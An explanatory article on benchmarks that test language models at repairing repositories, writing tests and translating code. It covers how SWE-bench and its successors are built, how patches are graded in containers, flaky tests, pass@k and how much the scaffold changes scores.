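# Benchmarks for software-engineering work by language models: fixing repositories, writing tests and translating code

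## What these benchmarks ask a model to do

A software-engineering benchmark for language models is a fixed set of programming tasks with a grader, a program that determines whether each answer passes. Developers and researchers use these benchmarks to compare systems, usually by the share of tasks each one completes. In the benchmarks described here, a model is given existing software and has to repair it, write tests for it or translate it into another programming language. The grader grades answers mainly by running code, and hardly ever by comparing their text with a human's solution.

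### The vocabulary, on one small function

The following Python function returns the last word of a text. It cuts the text at every space and hands back the final piece.

```python
def last_word(text):
    return text.split(" ")[-1]
```

A programmer who wants to check it can write a second function that calls the first:

```python
def test_last_word():
    assert last_word("open the door") == "door"
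```

This second function is a unit test, a short piece of code that checks one small part of a program. The documentation of *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, describes a test case as a check for "a specific response to a particular set of inputs". The line that starts with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that must hold. If `last_word` returns anything other than "door", Python raises an error and the test fails. If no error occurs, the test passes. A collection of tests is called a test suite, and developers commonly run it before accepting a change.

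The function and its test both sit in a repository, which GitHub's *About repositories* defines as a place for a project's code, its files and the revision history of each file. (GitHub is the hosting site from which many of these benchmarks take their material.) Suppose a user finds that `last_word("open the door ")`, with a stray space at the end, returns an empty text. The user files an issue, a written bug report or feature request. A developer responds with a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes into a project, open to discussion and review before anyone merges it. The change itself takes the form of a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add:

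```diff
 def last_word(text):
-    return text.split(" ")[-1]
+    return text.rstrip().split(" ")[-1]
```

The new call, `rstrip()`, removes spaces from the end of the text before the cut. In the same pull request, the developer adds a test that checks that `last_word("open the door ")` equals "door". This is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The original test passes on both versions, so it is a pass-to-pass test, which can catch a repair that breaks something else. If a benchmark builder turns this pull request into a task, the developer's merged fix becomes the reference patch, the known correct solution.

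### HumanEval and what it left out

Earlier benchmarks did not use repositories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the model they wanted to test had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. In one problem, the model must write `incr_list`, a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The solution is one line long. The model writes the body of the function without seeing the tests, and the grader then runs them, an average of 7.7 per problem.

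Codex, which Chen and colleagues trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each. GPT-3, the general model from the same laboratory, solved none. Difficulty varied widely even among these short exercises. A single answer from Codex had a 0.9 probability of passing `incr_list`, but only a 0.005 probability of passing an exercise to write a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

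Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when a model may try repeatedly. Their metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers passes. To estimate it they drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the 200 are all failures. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%.

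The lasting contribution was grading programs by running them. A programmer can write the same function in many ways, so resemblance to a human's solution is poor evidence of correctness. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a measure of text overlap that researchers had borrowed from machine translation, often gave wrong programs higher scores than right ones. For example, replacing `[-1]` with `[0]` in `last_word` changes very little of the text, but the function then returns the first word.

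HumanEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. The best models score 95% or more, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the data. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering*, describe HumanEval+, an extension with 80 times as many tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists even HumanEval+ among the benchmarks that are now useful only for continuity with earlier work.

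High scores on benchmarks like HumanEval leave much of a programmer's work untested. Each HumanEval problem specifies where the answer goes. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which moved the field to real repositories, the average codebase has 438,000 lines outside its tests, and the average human fix edits about 33 lines, often in more than one file. The model has to find where to make the fix, starting from an issue whose author may have seen only the symptom. It must also avoid breaking the rest of the codebase, which is hardly a concern in HumanEval because no other code depends on the function. HumanEval also doesn't test whether a model can judge code that somebody else has written. A developer who writes a test for an existing function has to do this, working out what the function should do and where it might fail.

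### Three jobs, three fixed points

An automatic grader needs something that it can take as correct. The three jobs differ mainly in what that is.

| Job | The model receives | The model returns | The grader runs | Taken as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A repository and an issue | A patch | The project's tests, on the patched code | The tests |
| Test writing | Existing code, often with an issue | One or more tests | The new tests, on code of known quality | The code |
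| Translation | A program in one language | A program in another | The new program, on inputs with known outputs | The old program's behaviour |

Repair benchmarks use known tests to check new code. For the stray-space bug, the model would receive the user's complaint and the repository as it was before the fix. The grader would apply the model's patch and run both tests. A patch that passes both counts as a success, even if it looks very different from the developer's.

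Test-writing benchmarks reverse this and use known code to judge new tests. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) observed in *SWT-Bench* that any repair task can become a test-writing task, because the reference patch supplies two versions of the program, one with the bug and one without. The model receives the issue and the faulty code and writes a test, which should fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one. An assertion that `last_word("shut the gate ")` equals "gate" does this. Without the final space, the assertion is still true, but it passes on both versions and so does not detect the bug. Failing on the faulty code is not enough, because *SWT-Bench* counts any error during the run as a failure, including a syntax error in the test itself. When the task is to write a whole suite with no reported bug to target, graders use other measures, chiefly line coverage (the share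 of the program's lines that run during the tests) and mutation score (the share of deliberately altered copies of the program that make at least one test fail).

Code translation has a commercial motive. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent about $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL, a mainframe-era language, to Java. A translation is correct if it does what the original did, so the paper counts a translated function as correct when it gives the same outputs as a reference function for the same inputs.

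That standard is stricter than it sounds. A programmer could translate the original, unrepaired `last_word` into Java almost word for word, because Java also has a `split` command. But Java's `split` discards empty pieces at the end of the list, so given "open the door ", with its stray space at the end, the Java version returns "door" where the Python version returns an empty text. The translation is wrong even though most users would prefer its result, because other parts of the program may depend on the old behaviour, including the bug.

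### Answering once and working through a scaffold

A model by itself only takes in and produces text, which is enough for HumanEval because each problem fits in a paragraph. A repository of several hundred thousand lines did not fit into the input of the models of 2023, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files whose words matched the issue. They gave the model those files and had it write a patch in a single response, without opening other files or testing the patch. Claude 2 had the best result, resolving 1.96% of the issues.

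The alternative is to place the model inside a scaffold (often called a harness), a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. At each step the model writes some brief reasoning and one command. The command might search the repository for a name, open a file in a window of at most 100 lines, replace a range of lines or run the tests. SWE-agent runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads before its next step. If an edit would introduce a syntax error, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error message. The model's answer is the state of the files when it stops.

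GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single answer and 12.47% inside SWE-agent. On a subset of 300 tasks, it resolved 2.67% with a single answer, 11.00% with a bare command line, and 18.00% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands. This suggests that a little over half of the gain came from letting the model act and see the consequences, and the rest from the design of the commands. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent cost an average of $1.59 for each task resolved, compared with $0.13 for the single answer.

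There are now many more scaffolds. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open ones. They each give the model between 0 and 37 tools, and together they use seven different ways of shortening the record of a long session. Every one that lets the model decide its own next step also lets it read, search, edit and execute code.

It is less clear how much the choice of scaffold still matters. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models with downloadable weights on the same 642 repair tasks in three scaffolds each. Scores differed between the best and worst scaffold by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling. Scaffolds had a clearer effect on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used. Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The small differences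 in score may be partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for one scaffold to outdo another.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found larger effects when space for the model's input was tight. Lewis held the model fixed and compared two settings of one scaffold. One setting shortened old command outputs as the input filled up and intervened when work stalled. With tight space, that setting raised the average share of fail-to-pass tests passed on all three benchmarks in the study. With ample space, the two settings had similar results on two of the three. Lewis concludes that evaluators should treat the model and scaffold together as what is being tested. Dan and colleagues report their scores that way, naming the scaffold and the reasoning effort beside each model. A resolve rate, the share of tasks in which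 the answer meets every grading condition, is therefore hard to interpret when its publisher names only the model.

### What a test cannot see

In all three jobs, a test checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to write down, and no scaffold removes this limit. Suppose a model repairs `last_word` with a shorter patch, `text.split()[-1]`. Without the quoted space, Python's `split` cuts at any run of whitespace and discards empty pieces, so the stray space does no harm and both tests pass. But an empty text now produces an empty list, which has no last piece, so the program crashes where the old code returned an empty text. No test covers this case, so the grader records the repair as correct.

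Real projects have the same gaps. Dan and colleagues describe a task from the open-source project flipt in which the model had to add a cache, a store for results that the program may need again. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that saved nothing and never found anything would have passed.

Ordinary tests miss other qualities of code entirely. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that running tests is not enough to show that generated code is reliable, because they often found the models' code less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code written by people. A maintainer reviewing a pull request can object on any of those grounds.

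A generated test can earn full credit and still miss bugs, because it is graded only against particular versions of the code. The assertion about "shut the gate " earns full credit for separating one faulty version of `last_word` from one repaired version, yet it would not detect the crash on an empty text. A translation can also pass with errors if the grader's inputs don't expose them. The Java version of `last_word` passes if the only input is "open the door".

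## How a bug-fixing task is made from a real repository

The history of an open-source project often contains everything a repair task needs, because a developer who fixes a reported bug commonly adds a test for it in the same pull request. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench by searching for such pull requests. Most later builders have adapted this method, usually to make tasks clearer, cover other programming languages or require larger code changes.

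### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with the most downloaded Python packages because widely used projects tend to have better documentation and more tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 projects, including Django, a framework for building websites, and matplotlib, a library for drawing charts.

A program then checked three conditions without running any code. Maintainers had to have merged the pull request. Its text or commit messages (the notes that developers attach to each saved change) had to refer to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24". The pull request also had to change at least one file with a word like "test" in its path. Only 11,407 pull requests, about 12%, met all three conditions. The condition on tests excludes many pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues dropped it for a separate set of training data, which needs no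 grader, and gathered 19,000 examples from 37 other projects.

The next step splits each surviving pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference patch, which contains all other changes. The title and description of the issue become the problem statement. Jimenez and colleagues left out comments posted after the developer's first commit because they might reveal the solution. The model starts from the code as it was before the developer's changes.

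Running old code requires old software. A Django release from several years ago may need an earlier version of Python and earlier versions of other libraries. Jimenez and colleagues read each project's installation guides and set up an environment by hand for every release version. One environment per task would have been more reliable but too much work, and one per project would have failed on the older releases. Inside the right environment, a program does the following for each candidate:

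1. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It applies the test patch and runs the affected test files.
3. It applies the reference patch and runs the same files again.
4. It compares the two sets of results.

A candidate is discarded if the installation or either test run cannot be completed, which usually removes about half of a project's candidates. Jimenez and colleagues also discarded tasks where the first test run stopped because a name did not exist. The new tests in these tasks probably call a function that the fix introduced, whose name nobody could guess from the issue alone. Each task also needed at least one fail-to-pass test. These filters left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

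The filters kept a larger share of pull requests from some repositories than from others. Django went from 16,914 pull requests to 2,880 candidates and 850 tasks, while Flask, a smaller web framework, went from 2,434 to 107 and then 11. Django makes up 37% of SWE-bench, so a model that is especially good at Django tasks has an advantage that the overall score doesn't show.

| | Mean | Median | Largest |
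|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the issue | 195 | 140 | 4,477 |
| Lines of code outside tests | 438,000 | about 400,000 | 886,000 |
| Lines edited by the reference patch | 32.8 | about 15 | 5,888 |
| Files edited | 1.7 | 1 | 31 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 1 | 1,633 |

A few very large pull requests raise the means. In the median task, the developer changed about 15 lines in one function, and there are 51 pass-to-pass tests.

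### One task: usernames that end in a newline

The task django__django-11099 takes its name from the project and the number of the pull request. It goes back to a bug report by Robert Grosse, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django has two validators, pieces of code that check whether a proposed username is acceptable. One allows only unaccented letters and the other allows letters from any alphabet. Both used this regular expression, a pattern that describes which texts are allowed:

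```python
r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The `^` stands for the start of the text and the `$` for its end. The part between them allows one or more letters, digits, underscores or the signs `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline (the invisible character that ends a line), so "joe" followed by a newline was a valid username. Grosse explained this in the issue, named the file and proposed a replacement, `r'\A[\w.@+-]+\Z'`, in which `\Z` matches only at the end of the text.

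The developer who wrote the fix found that `^` and `\A` behave identically here and changed only the end of the pattern. The published source code of Django has the new ending in both validators. Without the surrounding lines, the reference patch is:

```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'

 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
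-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Django already had a test for each validator, with a list of usernames to accept and a list to reject. The fix needed only one more name on each list of rejections. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from a later release, contains both additions. In shortened form, the test for unaccented names runs:

```python
invalid_usernames = ["o'connell", "jean marc", "trailingnewline\n"]
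for invalid in invalid_usernames:
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        v(invalid)
```

Here `\n` is the newline and `v` is the validator. The test passes only if the validator raises an error for every name on the list. The old validator accepts the last one, so the test fails before the patch and passes after it. The test for names in any alphabet works the same way. Both are fail-to-pass tests, although neither is a new function.

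Grosse's own pattern would also pass, even though it begins differently. A patch that corrected only one validator would fail the other validator's test. During review, another developer pointed out that the tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The author of the fix checked that the validators already rejected such names, but the later test file still has no case for this, so these two tests wouldn't catch a patch that accepted such names.

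This task is easy even by SWE-bench's standards. The issue contains a working solution and the place to put it, and the reference patch edits four lines by SWE-bench's count, which includes both added and removed lines. A model still has to find the right file among thousands, identify the two patterns that need the change, and change nothing else.

### Screening by people

Running the tests before and after the reference patch proves that the task has at least one passing answer, but not that a capable developer who had read only the issue could write another. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intended. The maintainers decided in the pull request discussion to retire the setting, so the new test requires a warning with specific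 wording, including the version in which support will end. A model is given neither the discussion nor the test, so it has almost no chance of passing.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with 93 developers who knew Python. Three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. They rated how much the issue left unclear and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution, each on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that the task was unfit for use. They also estimated how long the fix would take a developer. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task. It discarded 68.3% of the tasks. The tests were flagged in 61.1% of all tasks and the issue in 38.3%. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that were estimated to take more than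 an hour and choosing the others at random.

OpenAI concedes that its rule probably removed some sound tasks, but later evidence suggests that a strict rule was sensible. In *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), two engineers independently checked 65 candidate tasks for another benchmark. They agreed on only 40, which is little better than chance given the high share of flawed tasks (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After comparing notes, they judged 21 of the 25 disputed tasks to be defective, usually because one engineer had spotted a fault the other had missed. Using the stricter opinion would have given the right answer for all 21.

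Verified required about 5,100 individual reviews, plus training for OpenAI's reviewers, and has fewer than a quarter as many tasks as the original. Its tasks also tend to be quicker to fix. The reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, but only 45 of the 500 in Verified are in that group. Easier tasks alone don't explain why models score higher on Verified, since OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Still, the screening makes the benchmark less like ordinary maintenance, where issues are often vague and a developer can ask whoever reported the problem what they meant.

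### More programming languages

SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified contain only Python, so some developers built scaffolds that begin by analysing the code with a Python-only tool. These scaffolds don't work on Java projects. A benchmark in several languages exposes this limitation, but its builders must learn how to install and test projects in each language.

*Multi-SWE-bench* contains 2,132 tasks, curated by 68 expert annotators, in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C, C++ and Python. An earlier total of 1,632 tasks does not include Python. Kabir Khandpur and the SWE-bench team kept SWE-bench Multilingual to 300 tasks, from 42 repositories in nine languages, so that a full run is quick. Khandpur dropped about 30% of the repositories under consideration because they would not build on a local machine or took too long to build or test. For each remaining task, someone had to specify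 the installation and test commands by hand.

Khandpur also read the issues and rejected tasks whose issue lacked detail, whose pull request mixed several issues or took a different approach from the one the issue proposed, or whose tests would fail valid solutions, for instance by demanding a particular error message. Khandpur acknowledges that this selection favors small fixes, which are the most likely to have a precise issue and unambiguous tests. The median reference patch in SWE-bench Multilingual changes 10 lines.

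Comparing results across languages is also difficult because each language has its own small set of tasks. Khandpur reports results for seven groups of about 43 tasks each, counting C with C++ and JavaScript with TypeScript. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in Rust, even though the Rust fixes were longer on average. The model may be good at writing Rust, or these Rust tasks may happen to be easy in ways that the length of a fix doesn't reflect.

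Strict selection leaves very few tasks in less popular languages. Longtail-SWE, which Dobrovolskii and colleagues published in November 2026, covers 13 such languages, including Haskell, Kotlin, R and Swift. The automated procedure they built on keeps only tasks whose issue and tests appear to match, which was true of 1,096 of their 3,261 candidates. They also kept tasks with two kinds of fault that they thought they could repair: tests that require a name or value missing from the issue, and tests that may depend on incidental details of the human fix. This raised the number to 2,640.

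Language models then repair the tasks. One model tries to solve the task, and a judge model compares the attempt with the issue, the tests and the reference patch to decide whether any failure was caused by the solver or by the task. If the task is at fault, a third agent revises the tests or adds a clarification to the issue. The reference patch stays unchanged, and the revised tests must still fail without it and pass with it. The cycle repeats until three different judge models have accepted the task, which takes 4.2 rounds of repair on average. Dobrovolskii and colleagues then removed most of the tasks that a comparatively small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, solved in all three attempts. After a last round of checks, 202 tasks from 129 repositories remained. Only 68 of these would have been available under the original procedure for screening and installing candidates.

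For 63 of the tasks, the repairs changed only the tests. Dobrovolskii and colleagues graded the same patches by Claude Opus 5.5 with both versions, and 29.1% passed the original tests while 67.2% passed the revised ones. A score can therefore depend heavily on the tests, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily right, because tests that had become too lenient would also raise the pass rate. The engineers' check of 65 tasks gives some reassurance about the judges. They caught 49 of the 51 tasks that the engineers considered defective, though they also sent 7 of the 14 sound ones to repair. The error rate of the finished benchmark is still unknown, because those 65 tasks came from several stages of the process.

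Longtail-SWE uses computing time for much of the work that people did for Verified. It also loses realism in a different way, because the model may receive an issue that no user wrote in that form, with clarifications added and some hints about the implementation blanked out. Some of the models used to build it, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, also appear in the results, and Dobrovolskii and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour them.

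### Larger changes

A 15-line repair is a small part of a developer's week. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) aims for tasks that would take a professional hours or days. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories, including business applications and developer tools. People checked every task and added enough context to make it solvable. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model evaluated with the benchmark, explains that the tasks are split into three sets: public, held-out and commercial. Together, the sets span open-source and proprietary code. Only the 731 public tasks are open to everyone. Keeping the others private makes it less likely that models have trained on them, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for faults.

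A large change leaves more decisions open, so the original issue is less likely to specify everything the tests check. If the task's builder adds the missing details as extra context, the task becomes fair, but the model no longer has to work out for itself what the change requires.

In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to keep that part of the work. They started from enhancement proposals, the documents in which large open-source projects discuss a substantial change before anyone builds it. One such proposal suggested replacing Python's parser, the component that works out the structure of a program's text. A proposal describes the goal and general design of a change, but the developer must work out which parts of the system to modify. The 100 proposals average about 5,000 words, and the 29 software systems they belong to average 2.4 million lines.

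Peng and colleagues required each proposal to predate its implementation and to correspond to exactly one merged pull request. The pull request had to change at least 1,000 lines in at least 10 files. Requiring a single pull request makes it clear which code implements which proposal, but it probably also excludes many of the biggest changes, since developers often spread those over several pull requests.

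Grading is harder at this scale because two good solutions may share few functions. LoLBench's fail-to-pass tests therefore use only a system's public interfaces, the parts it offers to users and other programs. Few projects have enough such tests, so Peng and colleagues generated more. They made faulty versions of the human solution by removing a capability, altering a required value or changing the order of execution. They generated a new test whenever the existing tests missed a fault, and kept it only if it caught the faulty version. They also added tests where the original tests ran less than half of the solution's lines.

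Peng and colleagues ran 28 combinations of model and scaffold, and the best resolved 14 of the 100 tasks. An attempt with Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, one of the two best combinations, took almost an hour and cost $15.30 on average, or about $1,500 for a single pass through the benchmark. Each task is worth a full percentage point, so small differences between models mean little.

### Tasks written from scratch

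All of these benchmarks depend on changes that developers have already made, usually in public. According to the research group Epoch AI, the company Datacurve instead created 113 original tasks for DeepSWE, set in 91 active open-source repositories and covering five languages. The task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, so a model is less likely to have been trained on them.

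Each task also has its own grader, written by hand with many possible solutions in mind. It checks the program's behavior and accepts any implementation that behaves correctly. This addresses a weakness in SWE-bench, which takes its tests from merged pull requests. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, knowing its function names and error messages, and had no reason to allow for others.

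Peng and colleagues measured DeepSWE alongside several other benchmarks. They counted changed lines across the whole pull request, so their figures differ slightly from those Jimenez and colleagues would get.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Mean repository size (lines) | Lines changed, mean | Lines changed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 254,000 | 38 | 25 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2,132 | 206,000 | 224 | 64 |
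| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 270,000 | 300 | 173 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 67,000 | 1,670 | 1,492 |
| LoLBench | 100 | 2,394,000 | 5,499 | 2,774 |

DeepSWE's solutions are on average more than five times as long as those in the public set of SWE-bench Pro, but its repositories are only a quarter of the size. Its task descriptions also mention more of the classes (named groups of related functions and data) that the solution touches, with an average of 32%, compared with 14% in SWE-bench Pro and 7% in LoLBench. DeepSWE therefore probably tests how well a model can write a long, correct change more than how well it can find where the change belongs.

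Writing tasks this way takes a lot of labour because a person has to invent each change and write its grader, whereas the SWE-bench program could sift through thousands of pull requests. The tasks also lose some of the realism of mined ones. Grosse reported the newline bug because Django accepted bad usernames, and Django's maintainers reviewed the fix before merging it. No user asked for the changes in DeepSWE, and no maintainer has decided whether the reference solutions belong in the project.

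## How a patch is run, graded and scored

A repair benchmark hides its tests from the model until the model has finished. A grading program then adds the tests to the model's changed code and runs them. Grading is automatic, but the score also depends on evaluators' choices, such as the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts.

### From patch to verdict

Evaluators usually run each task in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project together with the versions of Python and other software that it needs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the group runs that benchmark, describes a bare Linux container with no network access. The grading steps go back to Jimenez and colleagues. For each submission, a program does the following:

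1. It resets the repository to the commit (the saved state) from just before the developer's fix.
2. It activates the right environment and installs the project.
3. It applies the test patch, which adds the hidden tests.
4. It applies the model's patch.
5. It runs the test files that the test patch changes.
6. It reads the log and records whether each test passed or failed.

Some submissions fail at step 4. A patch repeats a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where the edit belongs, and if those lines don't match the file, the patch can't be applied. The grader then tries to repair it by dropping unnecessary lines and recalculating the line numbers. If the patch still can't be applied, the submission scores zero. This failure was common in 2023. Claude 2 wrote 2,281 patches in the main experiment, and only 988 could be applied, including 302 that needed the repair. Scaffolds avoid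 most of these failures because the model edits the files directly and a program can generate the patch.

The grader compares the recorded results with two stored lists, the fail-to-pass tests and the pass-to-pass tests. Every test on each list must pass. A test missing from the log, perhaps because the run crashed before reaching it, counts as a failure. The grader ignores tests that failed even with the reference patch.

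Suppose that the task about usernames in Django has 50 pass-to-pass tests (an invented number) besides its two fail-to-pass tests, one for each validator.

| Submission | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Share of all tests passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0 of 2 | 50 of 50 | 96% | Not resolved |
| Only one validator corrected | 1 of 2 | 50 of 50 | 98% | Not resolved |
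| Both corrected, something else broken | 2 of 2 | 49 of 50 | 98% | Not resolved |
| Both corrected, nothing broken | 2 of 2 | 50 of 50 | 100% | Resolved |

The third submission fixes the reported bug but gets no credit, because one of the 50 older tests now fails. Scoring by the share of tests passed instead would give 96% to a model that did nothing. A project's maintainers would also be unlikely to merge a fix that breaks something else.

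All-or-nothing grading is less informative for very large tasks, where nearly every submission would fail. FrontierSWE is a benchmark of engineering problems on which a model may work for 20 hours. According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, FrontierSWE instead scores each task on a continuous scale, using measures such as how much faster the model makes a program.

The resolve rate gives every task the same weight, however hard it is. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the benchmark's reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and three tasks to take more than four hours. Failing all three would lower a model's score by 0.6 percentage points.

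### Faulty environments and unreliable tests

A correct patch can fail because of the environment it runs in. Some tests in Verified need network access, and some old versions of projects don't work with the libraries listed for them. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems and scores models on the other 484. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed its set-up and ran all 500.

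These omissions probably matter little. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that resolved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the 16 would gain 3.2 points. That is unlikely, since earlier leaderboard runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. But the possible error grows with the number of tasks left out. For example, a model that resolves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on all 500 could be between 71.6% and 76.2%.

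Flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, are harder to detect. A test may depend on the time of day, the order in which two processes finish or how busy the machine is. Because every test must pass, small failure rates add up. If each of 50 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch is rejected about 5% of the time. If each fails once in 100 runs, it is rejected about 40% of the time. Random failures mostly lower scores, because an incorrect patch could benefit only if a test that should fail happened to pass.

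One remedy is to run a known correct solution through the grader. Anthropic did this for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which models must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. The original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests for 34 of the 200 tasks. Anthropic attributed this to flaky tests and dropped those tasks. The SWE-bench paper describes a similar check, but it runs the tests only once with each reference patch, so a test that fails one time in ten would usually have gone undetected.

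Evaluators also have to decide which failed attempts count against the model. Epoch AI explains that the DeepSWE leaderboard counts an attempt as failed if the model runs out of time or space for its input, but excludes errors by the model's provider or the testing infrastructure. It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of failure occurred, because a slow server can make the model run out of time.

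### Several attempts at one task

Models usually produce a different answer on each run, so an evaluator may run each task more than once. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, applies to repository repair just as it did to HumanEval. The formula is again 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), for n attempts of which c pass.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and two pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, the share of attempts that passed. For k = 2, there are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and only one consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For k = 3, the result is 1, since any three attempts must include a success. Subtracting the squared failure rate from 1 underestimates pass@2 on average. That calculation allows the same failed attempt to be picked twice, and here it gives 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

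The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks, and its pass@2 score depends on how a model's successes are distributed across them. If one model passes two of four attempts on every task, and another passes all four on half of the tasks and none on the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@2 of 83%, but the second still has 50% because a second attempt never helps it.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. A benchmark's hidden tests identify the correct attempt, but a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. Pass@4 therefore describes what a model could achieve if a perfect checker chose among its four attempts. Comparing it with another model's pass@1, or presenting it as the chance that a user's request will succeed, is misleading. Brand and Denain recommend watching pass@1 from a single attempt, which is closer to what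 someone using a coding tool experiences.

Some scaffolds write several patches and choose one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. The score is still fair for that scaffold, because a user could do the same. However, writing several patches costs more, and the score doesn't show that.

Reporting only the best of several complete runs also exaggerates a result. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives an average of 59.0% over five runs on SWE-bench Multimodal, a version of the benchmark whose issues include images. The individual runs ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, so the best was 2.4 points above the average.

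### Scaffold, effort and limits

The same model can score very differently in two scaffolds. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports tests of several models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. One scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the model only a command line, and the other is Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The last column gives the scores that the models' developers published.

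| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by about four points in the developers' figures but trails it by about six in Terminus-2. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, scores almost 15 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and CAIS found a gap of 25 points for the older GPT-5. These differences are much larger than those Dan and colleagues measured on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

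Testing every model in the same scaffold gives them equal conditions but can still be unfair because, as Brand and Denain point out, developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. In their tests, some models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools they were given. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in their set-up, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. A common scaffold is a reasonable choice for someone who has to use that scaffold, but someone choosing between complete products would learn more from testing each model in the tool its developer supplies.

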